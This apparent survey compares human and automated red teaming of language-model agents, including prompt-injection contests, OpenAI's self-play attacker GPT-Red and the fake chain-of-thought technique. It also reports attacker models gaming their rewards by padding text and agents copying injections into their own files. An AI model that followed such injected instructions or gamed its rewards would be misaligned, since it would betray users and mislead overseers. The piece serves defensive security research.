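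Popcorn is the most interesting of these failures because everyone who solved it in the earlier data had used automation. People using programs could solve a puzzle that agents working alone could not. The models in *AIRTBench* are old, so this is weak evidence about what today's agents could do. The agents' reported speed advantages, which exceed 5,000 times on hard puzzles, are also a poor measure of effort, because people's times were measured from first attempt to solution, including any nights and weekends in between.

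### Why the results disagree

Different counting rules are probably the biggest reason the two studies disagree. *The Attacker Moves Second* counted a scenario as broken if anyone in a crowd broke it, while Mulla and colleagues measured how often an individual solved a puzzle. Each study's main result would have changed under the other's rule.

As groups, Crucible's manual users solved 28 of the 30 puzzles and its automated users solved 29, so the gap of 22 percentage points shrinks to one puzzle. Counting by group favours the manual users because there were many more of them, just as it favoured the crowd in the competition. Counting individuals in the AgentDojo study leaves three people who tried everything, and the algorithm beat two of them.

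"Automated" also meant different things in the two studies. On Crucible, a person decided what to try, wrote or adapted a program, and could change it after seeing the results. The same person often typed attacks by hand too. The AgentDojo algorithm followed a fixed procedure in which a language model chose what to try next. So Crucible compared people who had programs with people who didn't, while the AgentDojo study compared people against a program that mostly worked alone. The Crucible result, that people do better with programs than without them, is unsurprising and doesn't contradict the AgentDojo finding that a crowd can beat a program.

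The targets also differed. Each Crucible puzzle has a solution built in by its designers, and a program can easily check each reply for the flag, which suits an attacker who tries hundreds of small variations. In AgentDojo, the attacker had to get an agent to take particular actions, often despite a defence, with no guarantee that any attack would work. Many of the Crucible puzzles ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Mixtral, which were already old in 2025, whereas the shared AgentDojo scenarios included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The search algorithm had the most trouble with GPT-5 Mini, and a similar method might have looked much stronger against Crucible's older models.

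Finally, people in both studies chose how much effort to put in. Crucible's users picked their own puzzles and methods, and competition entrants spent more time on some scenarios than on others. Neither study assigned people at random to manual or automated attacks with the same hours for each. Doing so would remove much of this uncertainty.

### Severity and order

A solved puzzle on Crucible counts the same whether the user got a chatbot to repeat a string or got an agent to run unauthorized commands. In a real product, running unauthorized commands would usually be much worse. On the three puzzles that involved running commands, users who attacked only by hand produced about 29 of the 34 solutions. Users who automated their attacks had higher success rates on all three, but there were only about 25 of them. A developer could use these numbers to argue that either method is better at finding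 severe flaws.

AgentDojo has the same limitation. It counted each successful attack equally, whether the agent emailed a friendly greeting to a stranger, deleted a file or added an outsider to a company's Slack workspace. The competition's scoring favored short attacks, with $200 for the shortest successful one on each challenge, so entrants had no reason to look for the most harmful result. *Beyond Automation* (2026), a study of penetration testing, did grade severity, and some of its High and Critical findings came only from people working without a language model.

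Neither study tested whether human or automated red teaming should go first. In the AgentDojo comparison, neither side received the other's successful attacks, so nobody knows whether the algorithm could have broken the nine scenarios it missed by starting from a human attack, or whether the competitors would have saved time by starting from the algorithm's 20 successes.

One result in the paper bears on handoffs. Against a defence called MELON on a Llama model, the algorithm succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defence, and 95% of the time when the researchers gave it full details of how MELON worked. That information came from the defence's designers rather than a red team, but the result shows that an automated attacker can benefit from explanations and not only from examples.

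People also had to decide which successes were real. In a separate part of the study, an attacker model learned to raise its score without really defeating the defence, so the researchers verified all the attacks by hand. In the competition, human judges had to settle appeals when the automatic check went wrong.

Mulla and colleagues recommend a human-first approach, in which people find a promising line of attack and automation then explores variations. But they don't report whether the users in the 187 mixed cases started by hand or with a program. Crucible's logs record the time of every attempt, so somebody could use them to check.

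Mixed attacks succeeded less often than purely automated ones, but this does not show that mixing is less effective. Many of these users may have turned to automation only after failing by hand, which would leave the mixed group with the harder puzzles. Others may have written a program, seen it fail and gone back to typing. These two sequences would support different advice, and the 63.1% figure combines them.

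### Stronger automated attackers since

In 2024, human attackers appeared to be much more effective than automated ones. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, reported that people succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that automated attacks had reportedly beaten less than 10% of the time. They warned that the comparison was not like for like, because people could hold a long conversation with the model while the automated attacks had only one turn.

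That restriction soon disappeared. In *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (2025), researchers first got a language model to comply with requests to attack other models. The model then planned its attacks and adapted them over a conversation. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the attacker, this human-first method succeeded 97.5% of the time against GPT-4o, a result the paper describes as matching expert human red teamers. Scale AI, the company behind both studies, wrote a little more cautiously that the method was "not quite as effective" as a professional team. By May 2026, *MT-JailBench* (2026) was comparing five automated multi-turn attack methods.

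Automated prompt injection has also improved. In *Agent Against Agent*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) built an attacker called PIMiner that keeps a library of strategies and updates it after each round of attacks. The 2025 search algorithm started afresh on every scenario, so it couldn't use what had worked elsewhere. With at most ten attempts per scenario, PIMiner succeeded in 86.7% of sampled AgentDojo scenarios against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 53.3% against GPT-5.1, but only 3.3% against Claude Opus 4.5.

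Wang and colleagues also compare PIMiner with people, using scenarios from a later public competition. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, PIMiner succeeded on its first attempt in 28.6% of scenarios, while human attackers averaged 1.0%. This comparison is unfair to people because their average presumably includes beginners and failed experiments, whereas the earlier study, *The Attacker Moves Second*, favoured them by counting the best result from a crowd. PIMiner had also practised against Claude Sonnet 4.5 on other scenarios, and its 28.6% represents only six successes in 21 test scenarios.

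Other developers train the attacker model itself, which takes much more compute. OpenAI trained GPT-Red against a varied set of defenders so that its attacks would work on unfamiliar targets, and later compared it with human prompt-injection testers.

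## OpenAI's GPT-Red against human prompt-injection testers

OpenAI published its comparison in July 2026. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for people, a far bigger lead than either side had in the 2025 studies. The human figure comes from a public competition held months earlier, and its meaning depends on how success was counted there.

### The human side

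In late 2025, Gray Swan ran a public contest called the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. Its partners included the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports that 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents with tools for jobs such as shopping or home automation, 15 involved coding agents, and eight involved agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard.

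Each scenario was a conversation that stopped partway through a task. The participant wrote text for one spot that an outsider could plausibly control, such as a product review or a comment in a code file, and the agent then took its next turn. Participants could read the conversation so far and knew which action the agent had to take. In one scenario, a user wanted help finding urgent emails, and the attacker had to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read. Real attackers rarely know this much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the participants' success rates as an upper limit for attacks that get only one turn.

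In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two tests. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model then judged the agent's reply to its user, mainly on whether the reply gave any sign of the attack. For example, an attack that got an agent to insert a backdoor would fail if the agent then warned its user about a suspicious instruction. Of the attacks that caused the harmful action, about 53% also passed the second test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 24% did on Claude Opus 4.5.

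Concealment is part of severity because users can't reverse damage they don't know about. The contest didn't grade severity in any other way, so hiding an email counted as much as planting a backdoor.

Participants could watch an attack play out and revise it before submitting it for judgment. Dziemian and colleagues count each draft as an attempt, which gives success rates from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all models, about 3% of attempts succeeded, compared with 13% of submissions. The share of scenarios that participants broke was much higher. Of the 37 scenarios that remained after excluding four from a pilot round, they broke all 37 on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 13 (35%) on Claude Opus 4.5, the lowest share for any model.

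CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues for such contests on the grounds that real attackers keep tailoring their methods to each target, so security tests have to keep changing too. GPT-Red is an attempt to automate that tailoring.

### Learning by self-play

OpenAI's researchers started GPT-Red as a copy of GPT-5.5, the company's best model at the time, and trained it by self-play, in which an attacker and its opponents learn together. The training software picks a task, such as searching the web, and a defender model to carry it out. It also picks where the attacker may insert text and the attack's goal, such as sending simulated private data to an outsider. GPT-Red tests and revises its attack on the defender, then submits one final version (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026).

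GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender carries out the attack's goal. An attack that breaks the rules, for instance by changing something a real outsider couldn't reach, earns nothing. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and finishing its user's task. Both models learn from the result before the next round begins.

Because the defenders also improve during training, an attack that works at one point may fail later, and GPT-Red then has to find another. In a smaller experiment, the attacker's success rate dipped whenever the defender learned to resist a strategy, then recovered once the attacker found a new one. The first attacks were crude commands to ignore earlier instructions, and more elaborate ones appeared much later.

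In self-play with only one defender, attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks, much as they did in Tava's experiment. The researchers had more success with many defenders at once, each with its own weaknesses. When they trained attackers alone, against defenders that never changed, the attackers did well mainly against those defenders.

Testing attacks before submitting them also makes a large difference. In a test with an untrained attacker, refining one attack step by step worked better than making the same number of independent attempts. GPT-Red's training used about as much compute as OpenAI uses for the equivalent stage of training its recent GPT-5 models.

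OpenAI had already built a similar attacker for Atlas, a browser in which ChatGPT can click and type for the user. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how this attacker tested attacks in a simulator and read the target's reasoning, which outsiders can't see. In one demonstration, a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had only wanted an out-of-office reply.

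The Atlas attacker also found strategies that had appeared neither in OpenAI's human red-teaming campaign nor in outside reports. This is useful evidence about which should go first, because it shows what automation added after people had done their own testing. But the evidence is thin, because OpenAI didn't say what the strategies were, how many people took part in the campaign or how long they spent on it. Human testers may tend to miss such strategies, or the campaign may just have been too short to find them.

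### What the 13% measures

OpenAI made an internal copy of the arena for its July comparison. Its announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), presents the two figures as the shares of scenarios in which each side succeeded against GPT-5.1. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training.

If the 13% were the share of scenarios the crowd broke, it would contradict the arena's own data. GPT-5.1 joined the contest only for the second main wave and drew fewer attempts than any other model, but people still broke it in at least 13 scenarios. The organizers kept 109 successful attacks against it, with no more than nine from any one scenario, so the attacks must span at least 13. That is 35% of the full 37 scenarios, and probably a larger share of those open in the second wave, which fits the statement by Dziemian and colleagues that every model was broken in at least 35% of scenarios.

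So the 13% probably measures something else. Wallace and colleagues describe the result as an average attack success rate. They took a set of scenarios with human-written attacks, removed each attack and had GPT-Red write a new one in its place. That suggests the human figure is the success rate of a typical recorded attack, with no credit for the best result in the crowd. Another clue is that GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack without testing it first. One untested attempt would be unlikely to match the combined efforts of hundreds of competitors. (The arena's overall success rate per submission was also 13%, but that covers all 13 models and may be a coincidence.)

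A typical human attack would be a weak baseline for GPT-Red. In the organizers' collection, only 109 of 2,679 attacks (4%) came from people attacking GPT-5.1. If OpenAI used a similar mix, most of the human attacks were written for other models, while GPT-Red tailored all of its attacks to GPT-5.1. Replaying attacks also lowers the human score, since many failed when the organizers reran them on the same model they had originally worked on. But the collection contains only attacks that had succeeded at least once, which would help the human score.

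The gap also shrinks quickly if people get more than one attempt. Thirteen independent attempts with a 13% chance each would break about 84% of scenarios, the same as GPT-Red. Real attempts overlap, so people would need more than thirteen. The Decoder reported that on another Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred.

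### Access, feedback and rules

Both sides could experiment before committing to an attack, but they worked under quite different conditions.

| | People in the arena | GPT-Red |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on the target | Drafts before each submission | Repeated queries before one final attack |
| Feedback | The agent's response, with a verdict on request | A full record of the defender's behaviour, judges' feedback and often word probabilities |
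| Knowledge of the target | Model names hidden | Long training against other OpenAI models |
| Targets | 13 models, chosen freely | GPT-5.1 only |

GPT-Red and the human testers may have attacked GPT-5.1 in different modes. The model ran with its step-by-step reasoning switched off in the arena, but the July comparison may have used roughly high reasoning, as OpenAI's later robustness tests did with the same setup. It's hard to say which side this would favour. When the arena's organizers replayed attacks on Kimi K2, 35% succeeded without reasoning and 30% with it.

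The two-part success test, which required an attack to cause a harmful action and stay hidden from the user, could matter more. OpenAI doesn't say in the announcement whether its copy of the arena kept the second requirement. On the most robust models in the original contest, more than half of the attacks that caused the harmful action failed to stay hidden. If OpenAI dropped that requirement for GPT-Red but kept it for people, the change would have at least doubled GPT-Red's relative advantage on such models.

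The comparison with GPT-5.5 is a better guide to GPT-Red's strength as an attacker, because the two models could use the same tools. GPT-5.5 did much better once it could test its attacks on the defender, but GPT-Red still beat it, even when both had the same number of queries. Self-play therefore added something that a capable model with good feedback lacked. The comparison doesn't show whether GPT-Red would beat a crowd that spent weeks attacking GPT-5.1 alone. Wallace and colleagues warn that their result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than people in general, who may think of scenarios or whole classes of attack that it never considers.

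### The fake chain of thought

One technique, the fake chain of thought, allows a closer comparison of what GPT-Red and the human testers found. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In a fake one, the attacker's text imitates that reasoning, and the model may accept the attacker's conclusion as its own.

OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with discovering a "novel class" of attack, "Fake Chain of Thought", which succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. But people in the arena had used a strategy of the same name. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the human attempts into 27 strategies, and this one had the highest success rate.

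GPT-Red's discovery and the attacks in the arena use the same technique, though the wording and settings vary. OpenAI calls the discovery a direct prompt injection in its announcement, meaning that a chatbot's own user tries to override the developer's instructions. Every attack in the arena was indirect, with the text hidden in something the agent read. But the main example that Wallace and colleagues give is also indirect, because GPT-Red planted it in a search result to steal simulated user data.

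Human testers probably used the technique first. The contest took place in the last quarter of 2025, and its results came out in March 2026, four months before OpenAI announced GPT-Red. OpenAI does not say when the early version discovered the technique, but Wallace and colleagues write that they had trained GPT-Red's precursors over the previous six months, which would put the start around January 2026. People may have been first by only a few weeks, however, since OpenAI already had its Atlas attacker in December.

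OpenAI could also have learned of the human attacks, because the arena's organizers gave each developer the attacks on its own models and at least one OpenAI researcher is an author of both papers. That doesn't show that GPT-Red learned the technique from people, and self-play could well have produced it independently. Wallace and colleagues say the technique was "independently novel" when they found it, while acknowledging that another group found it at about the same time. But "novel" is too strong a word, because contestants were already using the technique in thousands of attempts.

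GPT-Red may have contributed a much stronger version of the technique. In the arena, the technique succeeded in 4.3% of 13,878 attempts, compared with more than 95% for OpenAI's attacks on GPT-5.1. These rates aren't directly comparable, since the human rate includes drafts, covers 13 models and counts only concealed attacks as successes. Still, the technique doesn't stand out in the human data. The runner-up strategy succeeded in 4.1% of attempts, and the small gap may not mean much, because language models assigned the strategy labels and a typical attempt carried about four of them. When the organizers replayed successful attacks on other models, three other strategies did slightly better. Human testers had the idea, along with many others, but it seems to have taken an attacker with a great deal of practice to make it work almost every time.

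### Human attacks as seeds for GPT-Red

OpenAI has begun to use this division of labour deliberately. In one human-first handoff, people supply an attack they devised and GPT-Red searches for variations. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-Red responds well to a few examples or to general guidance about strategy, so people could pass on either sample attacks or an explanation of how to attack. Dylan Hunn, one of its creators, called it "very, very good at finding exactly what will work", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026). OpenAI hasn't given success rates for searches with and without a human-supplied attack, which would show how much the handoff contributes.

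The arena results suggest that an attack that beats a robust model is likely to be a more useful seed for an automated attacker, though such attacks are rarer and take more human time. The organizers' collection includes only 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest target, and between 44% and 81% of them worked on each of the other models. The collection also has 276 attacks that had beaten the much weaker Qwen3 VL 235B, none of which worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who picked seeds by counting successes would end up mostly with attacks that had beaten weaker models.

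Human testers are also needed where GPT-Red is weak. According to SiliconANGLE, it struggles with attacks that unfold over several exchanges and is limited in attacks hidden in images, and OpenAI will keep human testers on both. GPT-Red has these weaknesses even though Wallace and colleagues included multi-turn conversations in its training and gave it an image generator, which it used to produce a convincing fake receipt.

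The July comparison largely avoided both weaknesses. Arena attackers got only one turn, so they couldn't build up an attack over a conversation. Wallace and colleagues describe their human attacks as based on function calling, in which an agent exchanges data with its tools, whereas the original contest included eight scenarios where agents looked at a screen. People might have come much closer to GPT-Red in a test that allowed long conversations, since they had a large lead over automated attackers in such conversations in 2024.

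### The vending machine and other evidence on severity

OpenAI's most realistic test of GPT-Red involved a vending machine in its office. Vendy, an AI agent built by the company Andon Labs, runs the machine, talking with customers on Slack, setting prices and ordering stock. OpenAI gave GPT-Red three goals: cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, get Vendy to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red practised on a close simulation, then attacked the live agent and achieved all three.

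The direct losses from such an attack would be small, but the ability GPT-Red gained to change prices and cancel other customers' orders could do serious damage at a larger retailer. A developer would have good reason to rank this finding above most successes in the arena, which came from prepared conversations that did not involve a live business.

But people chose the three goals, so the test shows that GPT-Red can reach a harmful outcome once someone has named it, but not whether it would have picked out the most damaging outcome by itself. GPT-Red also had a description of the system and a simulation that let it watch the agent's actions, which an ordinary customer wouldn't have. OpenAI reports no human attempt at the same goals, so the Vendy test doesn't show whether humans or GPT-Red find more severe flaws.

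In another test, GPT-Red tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten scenarios that its training hadn't covered. It could apply lessons from one scenario to the next and choose which to attack, much as a human tester would. GPT-5.5, with the same tools, made similar progress on the easy scenarios and then stalled, while GPT-Red kept making progress. A developer who wants to know whether a well-defended system can be breached at all would learn more from GPT-Red, although a harder scenario isn't necessarily a more severe one.

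The most alarming finding so far may be that agents copied injections into their own emails and files, though only in simulation. OpenAI disclosed this in September, as Cross reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (2026).

### When the target is more capable than the attacker

Research beyond GPT-Red also supports relying more on automated attackers. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied how jailbreaking changes as targets become more capable than the people or models attacking them. They removed the safety training from 22 models so the models would agree to act as attackers, and tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs. The attackers used four published methods that imitate human persuasion and had up to 25 tries at each harmful request.

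More capable models were better attackers and harder targets. The researchers measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and found that success depended mostly on the gap between the two scores. Their median curve, leaving out a few unusually robust early Llama models, is

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] − 0.79,

where logit(*p*) is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). When attacker and target have equal scores, the curve gives a success rate of 31%.

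To forecast human red teaming, Panfilov and colleagues assumed that a person's score on the exam would stay at 89.8%. On their curve, this person would succeed 64% of the time against a model that scores 80%, but only 11% of the time against one that scores 95%. If that is right, human-first testing will find less and less as models improve, and developers will have to start with an automated attacker that improves with them.

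The researchers acknowledge that the forecast is weakened by people's ability to learn. Someone who discovers a trick on one request can use it on the next, which the four methods didn't do. People can also work with AI tools, so their ability to attack needn't stay fixed at an exam score. Panfilov and colleagues add that people discovered some strategies, such as spreading a request over several turns, that hadn't emerged naturally from automated methods but worked on many models.

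The arena results give further reason for doubt. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's score on a hard science exam and how often people broke it (a correlation of −0.31, which could easily be chance with 13 models). Attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time on Kimi K2, although the two models had similar exam scores. The developer's safety training seemed to matter more than general ability. Both results could be right, because the arena tested prompt injection and the capability study tested jailbreaks.

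GPT-Red is a different kind of exception, one that Panfilov and colleagues anticipated. They warned that their curve might not fit a model trained specifically to attack, because such training could make it far more dangerous than other models with the same exam score. GPT-Red started as GPT-5.5 and became a much better attacker. An automated attacker's advantage over people may therefore come as much from training to attack as from intelligence.

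UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports an automated attack that beat a safeguard against which human red teamers had achieved only one full success in more than 3,700 hours.

### Newer targets, later contests and Shade

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6, and when Wallace and colleagues replayed the arena's human attacks from 2025 on that model, none worked. New indirect attacks still succeeded 3.77% of the time on average against the version called Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). This compares old human attacks with attacks designed for the new model, so it is better evidence about the age of the attacks than about who wrote them. A crowd of people attacking GPT-5.6 afresh might also find attacks that work.

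Gray Swan held further rounds of the arena in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week contest with large prizes, in which people attack agents as companies deploy them. These contests should produce better evidence on severity than the first arena did, because a complete product has more parts that can fail than a prepared conversation.

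Gray Swan also passes what people find to an automated attacker called Shade. Shade is trained on a range of strategies, including real techniques from the arena, so each contest can supply material for the next version. This is large-scale human-first testing, with whole competitions as the exploratory phase. GPT-Red's training relied mainly on self-play, so comparing the two systems would be a good test of how much human examples help. Their published scores can't be used for this comparison because the systems attacked different models under different rules.

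Shade had up to 200 attempts per scenario against Reflection's model. In the 85 prompt-injection scenarios, individual attempts rarely worked, but a persistent search could still succeed in most scenarios. Reflection's own tests, which used one fixed attack message, had made the model look much safer, with attack success rates of 3.1% and 3.6%. Shade had trained against Claude models, so an attacker trained against Reflection's model might have found even more attacks that worked.

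## Passing machine findings to people and to training

The successes an automated attacker reports may include mistakes by the judge model and many repeats of the same trick. Reviewers have to discard the false ones, group the rest by technique, grade their severity and tell someone who can repair the fault. Many developers also use successful attacks in training, which can happen without anyone reading them.

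### Sorting 573 findings

Dreadnode, the company behind the Crucible puzzles, has built an agent that carries out most of an automated test. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes how an operator tells the agent in ordinary language what to look for, and the agent then chooses attack methods, runs them and writes up the results. In a trial on Llama Scout, a mid-sized open model from Meta, it ran 674 attacks on 68 harmful goals and produced 573 findings, 232 of which it graded Critical. One operator needed roughly three hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*.

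The agent records each finding for whoever uses it next, including the attack, the model's reply, the method, a link to the whole conversation, and a score from 0 to 1 for how fully the model complied.

The severity grades are less helpful, because a fixed rule derives them from that score and the type of harm. A score of 0.9 or more is graded Critical for harmful content but only High for bias, and lower scores get lower grades. A job advertisement in gendered language was graded High, just one level below a complete ransomware program. Most reviewers would probably put them much further apart. The grades mainly reflect how fully the model complied, rather than how much harm the answer could do.

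The headline success rate of 85% also needs checking. Of the 674 attacks, 401 produced full jailbreaks (59.5%), 20 produced partial ones and 253 ended in refusals. The 85% seems to come from dividing the 573 findings by the 674 attacks. But only 421 attacks succeeded even partially, so if each attack yields at most one finding, at least 152 findings must be refusals. The agent graded 152 findings as Low, and these are probably the same ones. A reviewer who read all 573 findings would spend about a quarter of the time on failed attacks.

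The trial used the same model to write the attacks and to judge them. Dheekonda and colleagues warn that such judges can overstate severity, for example by scoring a partial answer with safety disclaimers as a full jailbreak. Their software therefore lets a person reclassify any finding, record the reason and see the updated totals. Help Net Security argues that this triage becomes the valuable skill once one operator can run hundreds of attacks in an afternoon. Dheekonda also told the site that he hadn't coordinated disclosure with Meta before publishing, so the people best placed to fix the model didn't get the findings first.

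Grouping attacks by technique can considerably reduce how much people have to read. In *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living*, the cloud company Lambda clustered 1,433 winning attacks from a competition and reported that essentially the same technique got a fake approval past an expenses agent and made a supply agent order fifty times too much. Teams that test each product separately would log these as two unrelated problems.

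### A larger collection and a weaker defence

Repetition does more damage when the attacks go straight into training. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, November 2026) reports on an experiment by researchers from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH. They ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. They then retrained one copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen.

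| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken, out of 560 | 385 (68.75%) | 187 (33.39%) |
| Working attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Working attacks per broken task | 18.5 | 22.9 |
| Test tasks hijacked after retraining, out of 40 (worst of three attacks) | 19 (47.5%) | 11 (27.5%) |

PISmith found more attacks and broke twice as many tasks as the other tool, but the attacks it collected produced the weaker defence. A developer choosing between the tools by success rate or scenario coverage would have picked the wrong one for building a defence.

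The researchers attribute at least part of the gap to attack tools repeating the same trick. Once a tool finds one that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it tends to reuse it across tasks. A model retrained on thousands of rewordings of that trick may learn to resist it and little else. The third row of the table is consistent with this explanation, since PISmith had fewer working attacks per broken task than RL-Hammer. If PISmith's collection was the more repetitive one, the repetition must have been across tasks, where scenario coverage can't detect it.

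The experiment used only 40 test tasks, which the researchers picked because simple attacks had already broken them on the unprotected model. The rates therefore apply to known weak spots, not ordinary use. Cost is one reason for such small sets. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the same three universities, also used 40 vulnerable cases for its adaptive attacks, because running every attack on all 420 of its cases would have cost too much.

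With 40 tasks each, two equally good defences would differ by eight or more about one time in ten. The larger collection also did worse in three of the four setups the researchers tried, but if each setup were equally likely to go either way, it would do worse in at least three nearly a third of the time. The tools may also differ in other ways. For example, RL-Hammer's attacks might have been more like the three used in the test.

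Other experiments support this explanation. *AutoPI* cites one in which researchers added automated attacks to a model's training, and the attacks turned out to cluster around two templates. The success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. *AutoPI* also cites jailbreak research in which the size of the training set was fixed. Models resisted unfamiliar attacks better when the set covered more skills. This is a cleaner test because the number of attacks can't explain the result.

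*Active Attacks* (2025) compared two automated attackers by training a model on each one's attacks, then testing each model on the other attacker's attacks. The model trained on the more varied attacks blocked the other attacker's, but about 30% of the more varied attacks got past the other model. The more varied attacker was also more effective, so variety may not fully explain the difference.

Narrow training can create a new weakness. *AutoPI* reports that when Anthropic taught a model to recognize injections in tool output, the training made early versions more likely to follow instructions in text that a user had pasted. A developer who retested only on tool output would have seen an improvement and missed the new weakness.

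### Rewarding new techniques instead of new wording

PISmith and RL-Hammer already had checks meant to force variety, but the checks compared wording. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025), which introduced RL-Hammer, reports that attackers gamed such checks. According to Zorz, changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text was enough.

Two years earlier, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI had worked on this problem in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They first had a language model propose many different goals, so that the attacker wouldn't repeat the same request. The attacker pursued different goals but still reused the same patterns, such as framing one harmful request after another as satire.

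They then let the attacker make a series of attempts at each goal and rewarded it for trying something unlike its earlier attempts. To compare two attacks, they converted each into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They estimated which part of the embedding reflected the goal, removed it, and treated what was left as style. The reward for each new attempt was

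style reward = 1 − (similarity in style to the most similar earlier attempt).

The attacker soon learned to raise this reward by padding its attacks with arbitrary text, so the researchers added a penalty for length. They also multiplied the rewards for success, variety and brevity instead of adding them, which made it harder for the attacker to offset a low score on one with high scores on the others.

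The results for jailbreaks of GPT-4 Turbo, averaged over ten attempts per goal, show how sharply success and variety can conflict.

| Attacker | Success rate | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, given one example | 1% | 0.67 |
| Trained only to succeed | 96% | 0.05 |
| Trained with a penalty for resembling earlier batches | 69% | 0.21 |
| Trained with the style reward | 79% | 0.48 |

The style reward recovered much of the lost variety but moderately lowered the success rate. Beutel and colleagues noticed that attacks from the attacker in the third row looked fairly uniform to a human reader despite a seemingly high variety score, so that score wasn't entirely trustworthy. The varied goals also had less effect than intended. When the researchers counted only attacks that achieved the assigned goal, the success rate of the attackers trained on series of attempts fell to 3%. These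 attackers had mostly learned to get some unsafe reply, whatever they had been told to ask for.

PIPETTE, the system that came out of the November experiment, instead defines novelty by technique. It groups successful attacks by the technique they use and gives the attacker an extra reward for finding one that uses a new technique. Changing only the capital letters should leave an attack in the same group and earn nothing extra, as long as the sorting is accurate. The earlier system from He and colleagues similarly kept a running dictionary of strategies and rewarded attacks that didn't fit the existing entries.

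*AutoPI* starts from a published list of 34 techniques and their variants, tries each one and counts how many work. A shared list lets researchers compare different attackers by the same standard, which is harder when each attacker's designers define variety for themselves. But the search can't deliberately try a technique that isn't on the list until somebody adds it. A human tester who discovers such a technique could pass it on as a new list entry instead of as a seed.

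Searching for variety can lower an attacker's success rate while uncovering more distinct vulnerabilities. *AutoPI* cites a comparison in which a search that only refined promising attacks succeeded 45.5% of the time and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while one that only explored succeeded 40.0% of the time and found 81. The second search would be much more useful to a developer about to retrain a model or plan repairs.

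PIPETTE also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request, so the defense doesn't depend on recognizing a particular trick. Standard attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average on two small models. Attackers that could revise their attacks about 250 times broke up to 10% of the 40 weak spots. The hardened Qwen3-4B completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original (64.95%, up from 61.86%), so it didn't become safer by refusing ordinary work. These figures reflect both the check and the reward for new techniques, so they don't show how much the reward contributed.

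The experiment suggests that people could usefully step in early in training, when, by the researchers' own measure, both tools' collections stopped covering much new ground. Somebody who read a sample of the successful attacks at that point could name the trick in use and direct the attacker elsewhere before it produced thousands of copies. Software testers have statistical methods for estimating when new finds will run out.

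A result from Google, which *AutoPI* also cites, suggests that such direction could help. A general adaptive attacker broke Gemini 3.8 Flash in 40% of scenarios within 150 attempts. When the researchers restricted it to a single technique, it succeeded in 64%. The general attacker could have used that technique too but evidently hadn't explored it fully.

### Taking over in the middle of a conversation

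A person can also take over an attack before it finishes. ARES, a tool that the AI company Faculty developed with SecureBio, allows this in tests of whether a model would help someone cause biological harm (Clarke, 2026, *Beyond manual red teaming*).

The expert chooses a topic, and ARES writes a batch of opening questions. For each question, it simulates a conversation between an attacker and the target model, then scores the conversation on criteria such as accuracy, detail, willingness to help and scale of harm. Questions that led to high scores guide the next batch. The expert sorts the conversations by score and opens one that looks promising, which they can continue by hand from any point.

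With ARES, the expert starts from the full conversation, parts of which a written report might omit, and can pursue a detail that the simulated attacker did not identify as important. Whether a model answers a dangerous question can depend on everything said before it, so an expert who received only the final exchange would have to rebuild the rest. GPT-Red passes findings in the opposite direction, from a person to a program, when it searches for variations on human attacks.

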